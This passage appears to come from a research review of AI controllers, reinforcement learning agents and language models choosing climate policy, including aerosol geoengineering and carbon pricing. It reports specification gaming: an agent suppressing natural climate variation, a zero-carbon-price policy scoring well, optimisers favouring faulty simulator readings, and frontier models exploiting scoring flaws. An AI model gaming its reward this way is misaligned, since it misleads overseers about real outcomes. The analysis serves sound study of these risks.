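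Other economists have found that aerosols are worthwhile. In *Climate Engineering*, Gramstad and Tjøtta (2010) added stratospheric sulphur to a version of DICE, and it passed a cost-benefit test. *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences* (Meier and Traeger, 2022) explains much of this disagreement. Models that leave out uncertainty tend to show large benefits from solar geoengineering, but the results are very sensitive to assumptions about how much damage aerosols do and how well they cool, and neither is well known. Estrada and colleagues (2026) say that earlier economic studies also lacked formal methods for estimating the damage from a termination shock, the very fast warming that could follow an interruption, including any irreversible changes it might trigger.

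Under a damage-pricing score, an AI's decision about whether to use aerosols would therefore depend on a few uncertain numbers, and whoever chose them would largely determine the plan. A temperature target with guardrails needs fewer such numbers, though someone still has to choose the margin.

### Learning agents

No learning agent published in 2025 or 2026 appears able to choose between aerosols and emissions cuts, though a wider literature search might find one that can. The closest examples can use only one of the two.

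*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which each agent represents a country or region and makes one decision a year from 2016 to 2085. The agent chooses no effort, half effort or full effort for each of clean energy, methane reduction and land use, and invests 0%, 3% or 8% of its output in preventive measures. None of the 81 possible combinations includes aerosols. The agents in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) play a similar game, in which they lose points for climate disasters and for the cost of policy and prevention.

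An older proposal, *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019), has the opposite limitation, because its agent could inject aerosol but not cut emissions. Each year, the agent would decide how much to inject in each of 73 bands of latitude. Its suggested reward depends on regional rainfall and temperature, not on global average temperature, so it would not test a pure temperature target even if the agent could also cut emissions.

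## Algorithms that steer aerosol injection in climate models

For about 15 years, climate modellers have used algorithms to control simulated aerosol injection. As in the simulations described earlier, the modellers set the path of carbon dioxide in advance, so none of these algorithms could cut emissions. But the simulations show what happens to the rest of the climate when an algorithm targets one temperature measure, three temperature measures, or a score that also includes rainfall.

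### How feedback control works

A modeller could calculate in advance how much sulfur to inject each year and then stick to the plan. Control engineers call this open-loop control. Cavraro (2024) explains in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* that this approach is very sensitive to errors in the model behind the plan. If the aerosols cool the planet less than the model predicted, the planet stays too warm because nothing corrects the mistake.

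Feedback control, or closed-loop control, repeats three steps, usually once a year:

1. Measure the climate, for example the global mean temperature over the past year.
2. Subtract the target to get the error.
3. Use the error to set next year's injection.

A common rule for the third step is:

injection = feedforward + Kp × (this year's error) + Ki × (sum of all errors so far)

The feedforward is a best guess, made in advance, of how much sulfur the target will require. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers, called gains, that determine how strongly the injection responds to errors. In *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) use no feedforward and set Kp to 0.8 and Ki to 0.6, with the injection in millions of tonnes of sulfur a year. With some illustrative temperatures, the rule works like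 this:

| Year | Too warm by | Kp part | Ki part | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 °C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.3 °C | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.1 °C | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 °C | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

By year 4 the planet's temperature is on target, so the Kp part is zero. The Ki part keeps the injection going, which is necessary because the carbon dioxide is still in the air. A much larger Kp would make the injection jump after every unusually warm or cold year, and a much smaller one would delay reaching the target.

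Without a feedforward term, the controller can respond to an event only after the temperature has changed. When Määttänen and colleagues simulated a volcanic eruption during an injection programme, the controller cut the injection only slightly, and the extra cooling lasted about five years.

A controller of this kind injects more aerosol when the planet is warmer than the target and less when it is colder, whatever the side effects. It does not search through possible plans or compare their drawbacks.

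### Why one temperature measure was not enough

Some early experiments injected sulfur at or near the equator. In *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026) explain why modellers have mostly abandoned this approach. Too much of the aerosol stays over the tropics, which become too cold while the poles remain too warm. The aerosol also heats the stratosphere, and in some simulations this stopped a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator.

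Global mean temperature can be exactly on target despite such an error. Half of the Earth's surface lies within 30° of the equator. If that half were 1 °C too cold and the other half 1 °C too warm, the two errors would cancel in the global mean.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017) introduced what has become the standard algorithm in *First simulations of designing stratospheric sulfate aerosol geoengineering*. It has three temperature targets, each an average over the Earth's surface:

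T0 = average of T

T1 = average of T × sin ψ

T2 = average of T × ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

T is the temperature at latitude ψ, and T0 is its global mean. T1 compares the two hemispheres, because sin ψ is positive in the north and negative in the south. T2 compares the poles with the tropics, because its weight rises from −½ at the equator to 1 at the poles. On the planet with cold tropics, T0 and T1 would be on target, but T2 would be off by 0.375 °C, so the algorithm would respond.

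To control three measures independently, the algorithm needs at least three things to adjust. It injects sulfur dioxide at 30° N, 15° N, 15° S and 30° S, and divides it up as follows:

1. The T0 error determines how much to inject in total, starting at 15° N and 15° S.
2. The T1 error moves some of it towards the hemisphere that needs more cooling.
3. The T2 error moves some of it out to 30° N and 30° S if the high latitudes need more cooling.

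Each measure has its own feedforward and gains. If the three targets conflict, global mean temperature has priority.

Kravitz and colleagues tested the algorithm on a very high emissions pathway from 2020 to 2099, and it held all three measures at their 2020 levels. But the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2017), where Kravitz worked, reported that summers became too cool and winters too warm. These errors cancelled out in the annual averages used as targets. The water cycle also weakened, as it did in G1.

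### Different climates that meet the same targets

Lee and colleagues tested how closely the three targets determine the rest of the climate. They ran three 150-year simulations starting from a pre-industrial climate, with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year to nearly four and a half times its initial level.

One simulation controlled only global mean temperature, with equal injections at 30° N and 30° S. At first it cooled the Northern Hemisphere too much. By the end, the Northern Hemisphere and the poles were too warm.

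The other two simulations had the same targets for T0, T1 and T2 and differed only in their feedforward. In one, Lee and colleagues included a best guess for all three measures. In the other, they set the guesses for T1 and T2 to zero and relied on the yearly corrections. Both simulations met their targets, but the first injected mostly at 15° S, while the second gradually shifted to 30° N and 30° S.

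This difference affected the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. With mostly southern injection, the AMOC kept weakening, though more slowly than it would have without aerosols. With more northern injection, it stayed at its pre-industrial strength. Lee and colleagues describe a loop that helps to keep each simulation on its own course:

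1. Injection in the south does less to protect the AMOC than injection in the north.
2. A weaker AMOC carries less heat north, so the Northern Hemisphere cools relative to the Southern.
3. The controller corrects this imbalance by injecting less in the north.
4. The AMOC therefore gets less protection.

In the simulation with more northern injection, the same loop ran in the opposite direction. A strong AMOC kept warming the north, so the controller kept injecting there.

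Rainfall declined in all three simulations, ending between 5% and 6.5% below the pre-industrial level. Given that the aerosols were offsetting about 5 °C of warming by then, the decline is close to the 4.5% loss in G1. This suggests that the loss in G1 did not occur just because the experiment dimmed the Sun instead of simulating sulfate.

The amount of sulfur also grew faster than the warming, though none of the three temperature measures would have shown this. Each degree of cooling required 9.5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year in the first 50 years and 13.4 million in the last 50. By the end, the programme would have injected nearly 70 million tonnes a year, about as much as four Pinatubo eruptions.

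Lee and colleagues then returned to ARISE-SAI-1.5, the 1.5 °C simulations that provide much of the evidence on oceans. They changed the feedforward so that the controller started by injecting sulfur at 30° N and 30° S and moved it to 15° only when the corrections required it. The three temperature targets stayed the same.

| Injection latitude | Original strategy | Revised strategy |
|---|---|---|
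| 30° N | almost none | about 25% |
| 15° N | about 20% | almost none |
| 15° S | about 60% | about 40% |
| 30° S | about 20% | about 35% |

The revised strategy met the same targets with slightly more sulfur in total. But between 2050 and 2069, the North Atlantic and the Arctic were warmer than under the original strategy, and the North Atlantic had more winter precipitation. Tropical rain shifted south, and parts of Asia and the Pacific were cooler. Many of these differences were statistically significant.

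Neither strategy is clearly better, and Lee and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Researchers have used the original simulations to study crops, monsoons and ice, and Lee and colleagues warn that some of those findings might have been different if the controller's designers had chosen other settings.

The evidence comes from one climate model, with one run of each 150-year simulation and three runs of the revised ARISE strategy. The AMOC changed much less in the 35-year ARISE runs than in the 150-year runs. Even so, the results show that three temperature targets can leave other important features of the climate undetermined. If an AI had only these targets, a technical setting that its designers barely thought about could control whether the AMOC weakened.

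### How the best strategy depends on the goal

The standard algorithm corrects errors but does not look for the best injection pattern. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for that pattern in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*. Their optimiser could combine injections at seven latitudes, from 60° N to 60° S, and every combination had to return global mean temperature to its 2008–2027 level.

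To avoid running a new climate simulation for each combination, they assumed that the effects of different strategies add up. For each degree of warming that the aerosols offset, the remaining change in some part of the climate is then:

Δy = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + x₇β₇, where x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ = 1

Each x is the share of the cooling that one strategy provides, and each β is the change that would remain if that strategy provided all of it. The optimiser squares the remaining changes, weights them by importance and finds the shares that minimise their sum.

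A small example with two strategies and made-up units shows how the weights affect the answer. Strategy A leaves an error of +0.2 in temperature and −0.4 in rainfall. Strategy B leaves −0.4 in temperature and +0.2 in rainfall. If A provides a share x of the cooling, the errors are:

temperature: 0.6x − 0.4

rainfall: 0.2 − 0.6x

No mixture removes both errors, because the temperature error is zero when A provides two-thirds of the cooling and the rainfall error is zero when A provides one-third. If both errors count equally, the best share for A is one-half, which leaves each error at −0.1.

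Brody and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in their climate model. Injecting in spring at 60° N and 60° S came close to restoring both global mean temperature and global rainfall, because it left the tropics, where most rain falls, a little too warm. But no strategy could do this and meet any of the other large-scale goals they considered. Without global rainfall as a goal, the optimiser could nearly meet five others at once: global mean temperature (T0), the temperature difference between the hemispheres (T1), the temperature difference between the equator and the poles (T2), the position of the tropical rain belt and the extent of Arctic sea ice in September.

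They also scored each strategy on how well it preserved the climate in every region. Prioritizing regional temperature put most or all of the sulfur at the equator and at 60° in each hemisphere. Prioritizing regional rainfall spread the injections over more latitudes, and left the tropics too warm and the poles too cold.

In practice, the differences between strategies might be hard to notice. With about 1 °C of cooling, the standard three-target strategy kept regional temperatures about as close to their earlier values as the best strategy the optimiser found. A better strategy for rainfall probably exists, but with less cooling than that, its benefit might be indistinguishable from natural variation. Brody and colleagues expect a real programme to take decades to reach 1 °C of cooling, if it ever does.

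The method's weak point is its assumption that effects add up. When Brody and colleagues used it to predict the results of the standard strategy, the typical regional error was about 0.09 °C for temperature and 0.1 millimetres a day for rainfall. That seems acceptable for a programme of a few decades. Simulations by Lee and colleagues suggest that the assumption becomes less reliable over 150 years and 5 °C of cooling, which is long enough for small differences between strategies to alter ocean currents.

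### Two controllers with different targets

Several countries might run aerosol programmes at once, each with its own goal. Määttänen and colleagues simulated this using two independent controllers in a very simple climate model with one upper and one deep layer for each hemisphere.

In one scenario, a country injects sulfur at 15° N to return the Northern Hemisphere to its original temperature. If it acts alone, the Southern Hemisphere stays about 1 °C warmer than the Northern, and the Indian monsoon loses about 7% of its rain. Thirty years later, a second country starts injecting at 15° S to restore the monsoon. Both eventually reach their targets, but only after the second country's controller, which has no temperature target, has cooled the Southern Hemisphere as much as the first has cooled the Northern.

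Neither controller receives information about the other's injections. Each responds only to changes in its own target, which is enough to coordinate them as long as both keep running. In another scenario, two countries with the same global target took turns stopping their injections for ten years at a time. The planet stayed about 1 °C above that target on average, partly because each country had a limited capacity to inject.

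These examples illustrate what could go wrong and are not forecasts. The model calculates the monsoon from only two quantities, the temperature difference and the aerosol difference between the hemispheres.

### An agent that learns its own strategy

A reinforcement learning agent finds its own rule by trial and error, guided by a reward, whereas a feedback controller follows a rule written by its designers. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the 2019 proposal by Christian Schroeder de Witt and Thomas Hornigold mentioned earlier, did not report a trained agent. Their climate model took about 15 hours to simulate a year on one processor, so they planned to replace it with a much faster neural network. With ten possible amounts of aerosol in each of the 73 latitude bands, the agent would have had 10⁷³ combinations to choose from every year.

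The proposed reward depended on the place with the largest combined change in rainfall and temperature. An agent could not have improved this reward by protecting most regions and sacrificing one. But each training run would have lasted only ten years, so the agent would have had no incentive to account for later effects.

Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a smaller version of the problem in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They used an older climate model with a simplified ocean without currents, and let the agent set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes. In their simulations, carbon dioxide doubled instantly from 390 to 780 parts per million, which would have warmed the planet by 2.67 °C over 30 years without aerosols.

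The agent was a neural network. Each month it received maps of the changes in temperature and in rainfall minus evaporation, and chose new aerosol amounts. After 30 simulated years, the climate model returned to its starting point and the agent tried again.

Its reward for each month was:

r = −√[(D_T / D_T,2×)² + (D_PE / D_PE,2×)²]

D_T is the average temperature error. To calculate it, Quan and colleagues averaged the temperature around each circle of latitude and over five years, subtracted the present-day value, took the absolute value, and averaged the results over all latitudes. D_PE is the same quantity for rainfall minus evaporation. The terms marked 2× are the same errors with doubled carbon dioxide and no aerosols. Dividing by them puts temperature and water on the same scale.

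A month with no error scores 0, and a month with the full effect of doubled carbon dioxide scores −√2, or about −1.41. The total score is the sum over 360 months.

This reward would detect errors that global mean temperature misses. If half the planet were 1 °C too cold and half 1 °C too warm, D_T would be 1 °C even though the global mean would be on target. But the reward could still miss a drought in India if extra rain over the Pacific at the same latitude offset it.

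### The agent's score of −99

In the first task, the agent had to keep the climate in its present state from the moment carbon dioxide doubled. It began with random choices, scoring about −400, and reached −99 after 34 training runs. The best strategy that used the same amount of aerosol everywhere and at all times scored −124.

Dividing these totals by 360 gives about −0.28 a month for the agent and −0.34 for constant aerosols. If temperature and water contributed equally, the average errors would be about 19% and 24% of those in a world with doubled carbon dioxide and no aerosols. Much of the remaining error was natural variation, which no strategy could be expected to remove.

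The agent did better on both parts of the reward. In an earlier study with the same climate model, George Ban-Weiss and Ken Caldeira found an aerosol pattern that improved temperature but worsened rainfall minus evaporation. The agent still left the tropics slightly too cold and the poles too warm.

Keeping aerosols constant is an easy strategy to beat. Quan and colleagues did not compare their agent with the standard feedback algorithm, so the result shows that an agent can learn a sensible strategy, but not that learning works better than existing methods.

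### Heavy use of aerosols when warming has already happened

In the second task, spraying began about five years after carbon dioxide doubled, when the planet was 1.5 °C warmer than the target. The agent started with almost 50% more aerosol than it needed in the long run, then cut back to that level within ten years. When it only had to prevent warming, it used about the same amount throughout.

The energy-balance equation used earlier to compare aerosols with emissions cuts explains the difference. Suppose the planet is 1.5 °C too warm and the aerosols exactly cancel the 3.7 watts per square metre from doubled carbon dioxide. Because the ocean cools slowly, the planet is still about 0.76 °C too warm after four and a half years. A 50% larger dose brings it back to the target in the same time, and the dose can then fall.

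A later start also required more injection in a more detailed climate model. In *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024) compared programmes that aimed for the same temperature but started in 2035 and 2045. In the last decade of the simulations, which ended around 2070, the later programme still needed about 20% more sulfur dioxide a year because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay.

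Quan and colleagues see the agent's early burst as a risk because it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to raise the amount of aerosol quickly while also testing the technology and its effects. The reward did not penalize a rapid increase, so it gave the agent no incentive to wait for such tests. This side effect of the goal could arise even if the final climate were exactly right.

The third task came closest to a pure temperature target. Spraying again began after the planet had warmed, but the agent's reward depended only on temperature within 30° of the equator, not on rainfall or on temperature elsewhere. The agent again sprayed heavily early on, but used less aerosol overall.

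The agent clearly outperformed constant aerosols on this task too, but Quan and colleagues found more room for improvement than on the other two tasks. The task still differs from a limit on global mean temperature, because the agent could not offset a tropical latitude that was too warm by overcooling another.

### The risk of rewarding an unnaturally steady climate

The reward treats every departure from the target as an error, including natural variation, so an agent could improve its score by adding aerosol in naturally warm periods and removing it in cool ones. This would make the climate steadier than it was before, although the designers had asked only for a return to present-day conditions. To guard against this, Quan and colleagues averaged the climate over five years before calculating the reward.

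Averaging reduces the benefit of such behaviour. Määttänen and colleagues put the typical year-to-year variation in global temperature at 0.11 °C. If each year were independent, a five-year average would vary by only 0.05 °C, so the agent would have less than half as much natural variation to remove. Years are not fully independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

The fix mostly worked. Quan and colleagues found no large changes in variability, but in the first task the agent scored slightly better than an undisturbed present-day climate would have, so they concluded that it was still suppressing some natural variation. The difference was small, and some of it could be chance, because the estimate of natural variation came from a single 30-year simulation.

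If the suppression is real, it resembles specification gaming, since the agent was rewarded for something its designers had tried to prevent. It also shows how a score can mislead people, because a score better than the natural climate's looks like success unless someone has calculated the natural climate's score.

### A controller that could also cut emissions

Cavraro outlines a controller that could adjust more variables than the algorithms above, such as the amount of particles sprayed into the stratosphere, the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air and a carbon tax. The controller would choose a combination that minimised a cost function while keeping quantities such as warming or changes in rainfall within limits. After each step, it would measure the result and calculate a new plan.

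He proposes this but does not test it, so it is unknown how such a controller would divide the work between aerosols and a carbon tax. Results from the economic model MIND, which could choose between aerosols and emissions cuts, suggest that the division would depend heavily on the limits.

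## AI agents searching for climate policy without an aerosol option

Most AI agents built for climate policy work in simulators that let them cut emissions but not use aerosols, which is the opposite limitation to that of the control algorithms in the previous section. Experiments with these agents therefore cannot show whether an AI would prefer aerosols, but they do show how a search guided partly by a simulated temperature can go wrong even when aerosols are not an option.

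### Seven systems in one simulator

*GCAM-GYM* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares seven systems that search for a climate policy in GCAM, a simulator of the world's energy, water, land, climate and economy. A policy sets a global carbon price for each of seven five-year periods from 2025 to 2060. It meets the target if simulated warming in 2060 is no more than 2 °C.

The interface has four controls: a carbon price, a subsidy for low-carbon energy, a coal phase-out and carbon removal. Only the carbon price has any effect in the simulator. The price runs from 0 to 1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide on a curved scale, so the halfway setting is 182.

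The systems range from simple baselines to a large language model:

- Random search raises the price by random steps.
- The heuristic tries three fixed price schedules.
- CMA-ES tries six schedules at a time and moves the next six towards the ones that scored best.
- GP-BO fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next schedule.
- LLM+BO searches in the same way as GP-BO, but starts from ten schedules written by a language model.
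- PPO is a reinforcement learning agent that sets the price one period at a time. It learned in a simplified stand-in for GCAM, and its neural network stayed fixed afterwards.
- LLM-ReAct uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also sets the price one period at a time. It receives the latest readings and its three most recent actions with their rewards. Its reply consists of four numbers, so it could not have proposed aerosols even in words.

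Each system made ten runs with different random seeds in each of three settings, for a total of 3,210 attempted simulations. The first setting concerned the cost of meeting the target, the second concerned the trade-off between cost and temperature, and the third delayed all feedback by one period. Results were similar in all three, and the scores below come from the first.

### How GCAM-Gym scores a policy

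In each period, a policy receives the reward:

r = 0.40 × climate + 0.30 × cost + 0.15 × equity + 0.15 × stability

The four parts are:

climate = −(T − 1.5)² if the temperature T is above 1.5 °C, otherwise 0

cost = −10 × C

equity = −G

stability = −5 × (rise in the electricity price − 0.05) if the price rises by more than 5%, otherwise 0

C is the revenue from the carbon price as a share of world output. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of emissions per person across five world regions. The total score is the sum over the seven periods, and the best possible score is zero.

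Temperature is the formula's only measure of the climate, and the other terms are also proxies. The formula uses revenue as a proxy for economic loss, so a carbon price high enough to end all emissions would raise no revenue and count as causing no economic loss. The equity term measures who emits, not who pays for the policy.

The reward formula penalises every temperature reading above 1.5 °C and gives no bonus for ending below 2 °C. The researchers apply the 2 °C target only afterwards, as a pass mark. They have not established which reference period the simulator's temperatures use, so its 2 °C may not mean 2 °C above the pre-industrial level.

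### A carbon price of zero in third place

| System | Simulations per run | Score (closer to zero is better) | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| LLM+BO | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| PPO | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| GP-BO | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| LLM-ReAct | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristic | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

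Each score is the average of the middle half of the best-policy scores from the ten runs. The seven systems had different numbers of attempts, so the table is not a fair comparison of them all. Among the four with 24 attempts, CMA-ES did best in every setting.

PPO left the carbon price at zero in every simulation. The recorded temperature in 2060 was 2.256 °C, so PPO missed the target in all ten runs, yet it scored higher than three systems that met the target in most or all of their runs.

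The reward formula shows how this can happen. At 2.256 °C, the climate penalty for the last period is 0.4 × 0.756², or 0.23. At exactly 2 °C it would be 0.10, a gain of 0.13. But for the cheapest policies that met the target, the total cost penalty from carbon prices was typically 0.20 for CMA-ES, 0.26 for LLM+BO and 0.27 for GP-BO. These penalties are larger than the gain, so to beat a price of zero, such a policy has to make up the difference through lower temperatures in earlier periods or through the other two parts of the score.

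PPO's lead over GP-BO is small and could be due to chance. The comparison is also between systems, not individual policies, because the highest-scoring policy in a GP-BO run may not have met the target. PPO trained only in the simplified stand-in, so it did not discover in GCAM that doing nothing is rewarded. Its network sometimes used the three controls that GCAM ignores, so it may have learned to rely on policies that had no effect when it was tested in GCAM.

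Even so, a ranking by score alone would have put a policy of no carbon price third out of seven. CMA-ES did best on both the score and the target, so the two need not conflict, but a system can get a respectable score without meeting the target.

An aerosol control would make doing nothing about emissions far more attractive. The cost term counts only carbon revenue, so using aerosols would not add to it unless the designers included them. Even with a carbon price of zero, enough aerosol to hold the temperature reading at 1.5 °C would remove the entire climate penalty. The economic model MIND's solution was nearly the same when temperature was its only limit.

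### Impossible temperatures

Some of the recorded temperatures must have been wrong. One policy found by GP-BO had a 2060 temperature of −0.66 °C and a carbon dioxide concentration of 113.7 parts per million, which is far below the pre-industrial level of about 280 and lower than any carbon price could achieve in 35 years.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the software that runs GCAM. After the simulator solved for a period, a check that was supposed only to measure how far the model's markets were from balance also altered the state of the simulation. When they ran the same policy without the check, the 2060 temperature was 1.96 °C and carbon dioxide was 467.5 parts per million. For the policy with no carbon price, omitting the check changed the temperature only from 2.256 °C to 2.291 °C.

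The check also contained a scaling error, and when a temperature was missing, the software could substitute the previous year's. One of the heuristic's schedules recorded 2.415 °C, which is warmer than with no carbon price, even though it charged for carbon. Losing some of the sulfur haze from burning coal could explain part of the extra warming. But Shindell and Smith's estimates of this effect, described earlier, were mostly below 0.1 °C, so a faulty reading seems more likely.

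An error in the temperature can change a system's score by more than the gap between two systems. A 2060 reading of 1.96 °C brings a climate penalty of 0.086, while a reading of −0.66 °C brings none. The scores of PPO and GP-BO differ by only 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator without the check to diagnose the fault. They have not validated that version as a replacement and do not claim to know the correct results. They say the effect of the faults on the ranking of the seven systems remains unresolved, so CMA-ES's first place and PPO's third place are both uncertain.

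### How a search finds faulty readings

An optimiser selects the plan that scores best, so it tends to choose one that a fault has made look better than it is. This is the regressional type of Goodhart effect described in the first section. Without that selection, random faults would mostly add noise.

An AI that picks the plan with the lowest temperature reading can appear to meet a 2 °C limit if it tries enough plans, even when none of them does. Suppose every plan would warm the planet by 2.1 °C, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The lowest reading would average about 2.02 °C with three plans, 1.91 °C with 24 and 1.78 °C with 1,000.

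Rare, large errors are more dangerous than frequent small ones because a single reading of −0.66 °C can make a policy win its run if its other penalties are modest. In the GCAM-Gym experiments, 57 of the 2,493 completed simulations (2.3%) contained a value outside the range that the designers had declared possible. These simulations were spread over 43 of the 210 runs, or about a fifth.

A search that learns from its scores makes this worse. After a false high score, CMA-ES moves its next schedules towards the faulty one, and GP-BO's statistical model predicts that similar schedules will also do well. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the search would have proposed different policies if the earlier readings had been right, so correcting the winner's score afterwards is not enough, and the whole search has to run again on repaired software.

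This can happen without any intention to cheat. CMA-ES and GP-BO receive only a score for each schedule and have no information about the software that computes it. Some frontier language models have exploited flaws in their scoring on other tasks, as a later section describes, but nothing in these experiments suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol did so.

Rejecting impossible values would catch some of these errors. The designers had set limits of 0 to 10 °C for temperature and 300 to 1,500 parts per million for carbon dioxide, but the software did not enforce them. Enforcing them would have excluded the reading of −0.66 °C, but not a wrong reading that was believable, such as 1.8 °C for a policy that actually led to 2.3 °C.

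The risk is greater for an AI that plans in a simulator than for one judged on measured temperatures, because research centres' estimates of the real global temperature differ by far less than 2.6 °C. But an AI would probably have to use a simulator to choose among long-term climate plans, since each real-world trial would take 35 years.

### Testing a simulator on the plans an agent uses

*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents one of the two policy games mentioned in the section on economic models, and this game includes more precautions. Its agents trained with a neural network that imitates CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model. CICERO-SCM takes almost half a second to simulate a year, too slow for millions of trials. The fastest versions of the network are about 1,000 times faster.

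A network like this could give wrong temperatures for emissions unlike any in its training data. To prevent that, the researchers trained it on 20,000 emissions pathways in which growth rates varied by up to 7.5% a year from the baseline, while the agents could change them by no more than 5%. They then randomly picked 1,000 of the pathways the agents had tried and ran them through CICERO-SCM. The network's typical temperature error was between 0.0002 and 0.002 °C, and the two models ranked the pathways in almost the same order.

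This is good evidence against common faults. A fault that affected 2.3% of pathways, as in GCAM-Gym, would have appeared about 23 times in the sample. But the sample would have had a 90% chance of missing a fault that affected one pathway in 10,000, and an optimiser might have found it. A more direct test would be to also run the highest-scoring pathways through CICERO-SCM.

### Rewards and options in other policy games

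The reward in the CICERO-SCM game resembles the score in the argument about aerosols. Apart from the costs of policy and prevention, each country loses points only for climate damage, which depends on nothing about the climate except global temperature:

damage = c × 0.003 × (ΔT)⁴ × (1 − P)

ΔT is the warming, c is the country's vulnerability, and P is the share of damage that its preventive measures avoid. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so it is more than three times as high at 2 °C as at 1.5 °C. The formula has no term for acidification or rainfall.

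The agents can reduce sulfur emissions but have no action that adds sulfur. Full effort on clean energy lowers the growth rate of both carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide emissions by five percentage points a year, so it removes some cooling haze along with the carbon dioxide. An agent can keep more of the haze only by doing less to clean up its energy supply.

In a version with ten different countries, some agents cut methane almost as much as possible, while others made moderate efforts on clean energy. Methane cuts bring quick cooling and leave the haze in place, which may be part of why some agents chose them. But the countries' costs also differed, by a factor of 10,000 for clean energy, so the result does not show that the haze affected the agents' choices.

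A follow-up, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, added negotiations between four identical countries. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the others, so it gains by doing less than its share. With medium climate damage and equal effort, every country scored −21.78. When one reduced its effort, its score rose to −21.69 and the others' scores fell to −21.87.

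Voluntary agreements did little to change this. The agents' combined score was worse than under equal effort, and warming peaked at 1.54–1.56 °C instead of 1.51 °C. A small penalty for broken promises reduced the peak to about 1.48 °C. With a large penalty, the agents kept their promises but avoided ambitious ones. The researchers present these results as a test of mechanisms, not as predictions about real countries.

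Cheap aerosols would change the incentive for this free-riding. A country that suffered enough from warming could gain more from cooling the planet than it spent, even if no other country cooperated. Because the game has no aerosol option, it cannot show whether an agent would learn to use one this way.

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses RICE-N, a larger game that also has no aerosols, to study negotiations. A region's reward comes from its consumption, which warming reduces by damaging the economy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import, what tariffs to charge and what to offer in negotiations. In one version, regions can form a club with a minimum level of emissions cuts and charge tariffs on regions that cut less.

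In all of these games, warming matters only through global temperature. Their designers wanted to study carbon prices and cooperation, and had no reason to include aerosols. Agents can't choose the aerosol plan because the action set doesn't include aerosols, but nothing in the reward rules it out. If a designer added aerosols without changing the reward, the argument that a temperature goal pulls an AI toward solar geoengineering would apply to these games.

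### Language models that follow their roles

Language models do not always choose the option that scores best, although the argument about aerosols depends on an AI doing so. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested four language models in 53 environmental policy games. The same model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and made one choice in each role, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly.

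In 41 of the games, environmental action by all four players was a stable outcome, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the stable outcome was for the industrialist to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist not to campaign and the citizen to buy the cheaper product. The researchers varied whether the model received a description of each role's motives and whether it saw the full table of payoffs, and they ran every combination five times.

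With the role descriptions, each model reached the polluting outcome in at most a tiny share of runs, even when shown that it had the highest payoff. Removing the descriptions while keeping the payoffs hidden made no difference. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, Qwen-32B reached the polluting outcome in 90% of runs and the smaller Qwen-7B in 65%, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it.

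These rates exaggerate how much the models ignored payoffs, because a run counted only if all four players followed theirs. If each player independently followed its payoffs 90% of the time, all four would do so in only 66% of runs. An activist that always campaigned would bring the rate to zero even if the other three players always followed their payoffs.

The 90% also doesn't prove that Qwen-32B was reasoning well about payoffs. In the games where the payoffs favoured environmental action, and with no role descriptions, it reached a stable outcome in 96.1% of runs when the payoffs were hidden but in only 16.6% when it could see them. A model that followed the payoffs would have done well in both kinds of game. Perhaps the instruction to act strategically, together with a table of numbers, pushed Qwen-32B towards the choice that sounded selfish.

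Across seven wordings of the roles, the same game also produced more than two different outcomes on average, and sometimes as many as five. If this carries over to climate advice, a model told it is an environmental adviser might recommend a different plan from one given only a temperature target and a list of costs, which is closer to the optimiser in the argument about aerosols.

This result may not carry over, since Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested only four small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each player also had only two options, and none of the options was an aerosol programme.

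### What language models recommend for lowering the temperature

No known test measures whether a current language model recommends aerosols when asked to lower global temperature, though one may exist. The closest studies compare models' answers with public opinion. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares the environmental attitudes and recommendations of 31 models with surveys of people in Germany. *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, by Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, compares several models' answers with the People's Climate Vote, a 2024 international survey.

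A model's answers to an opinion survey are weak evidence of what it would do if given a temperature target. Judging from the policy games, a useful test would give the model the same target with and without a role, and with and without an explicit score. It would also need to compare a version that lists aerosols as an option with one where the model would have to think of them itself.

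## Governments and companies working to a temperature target

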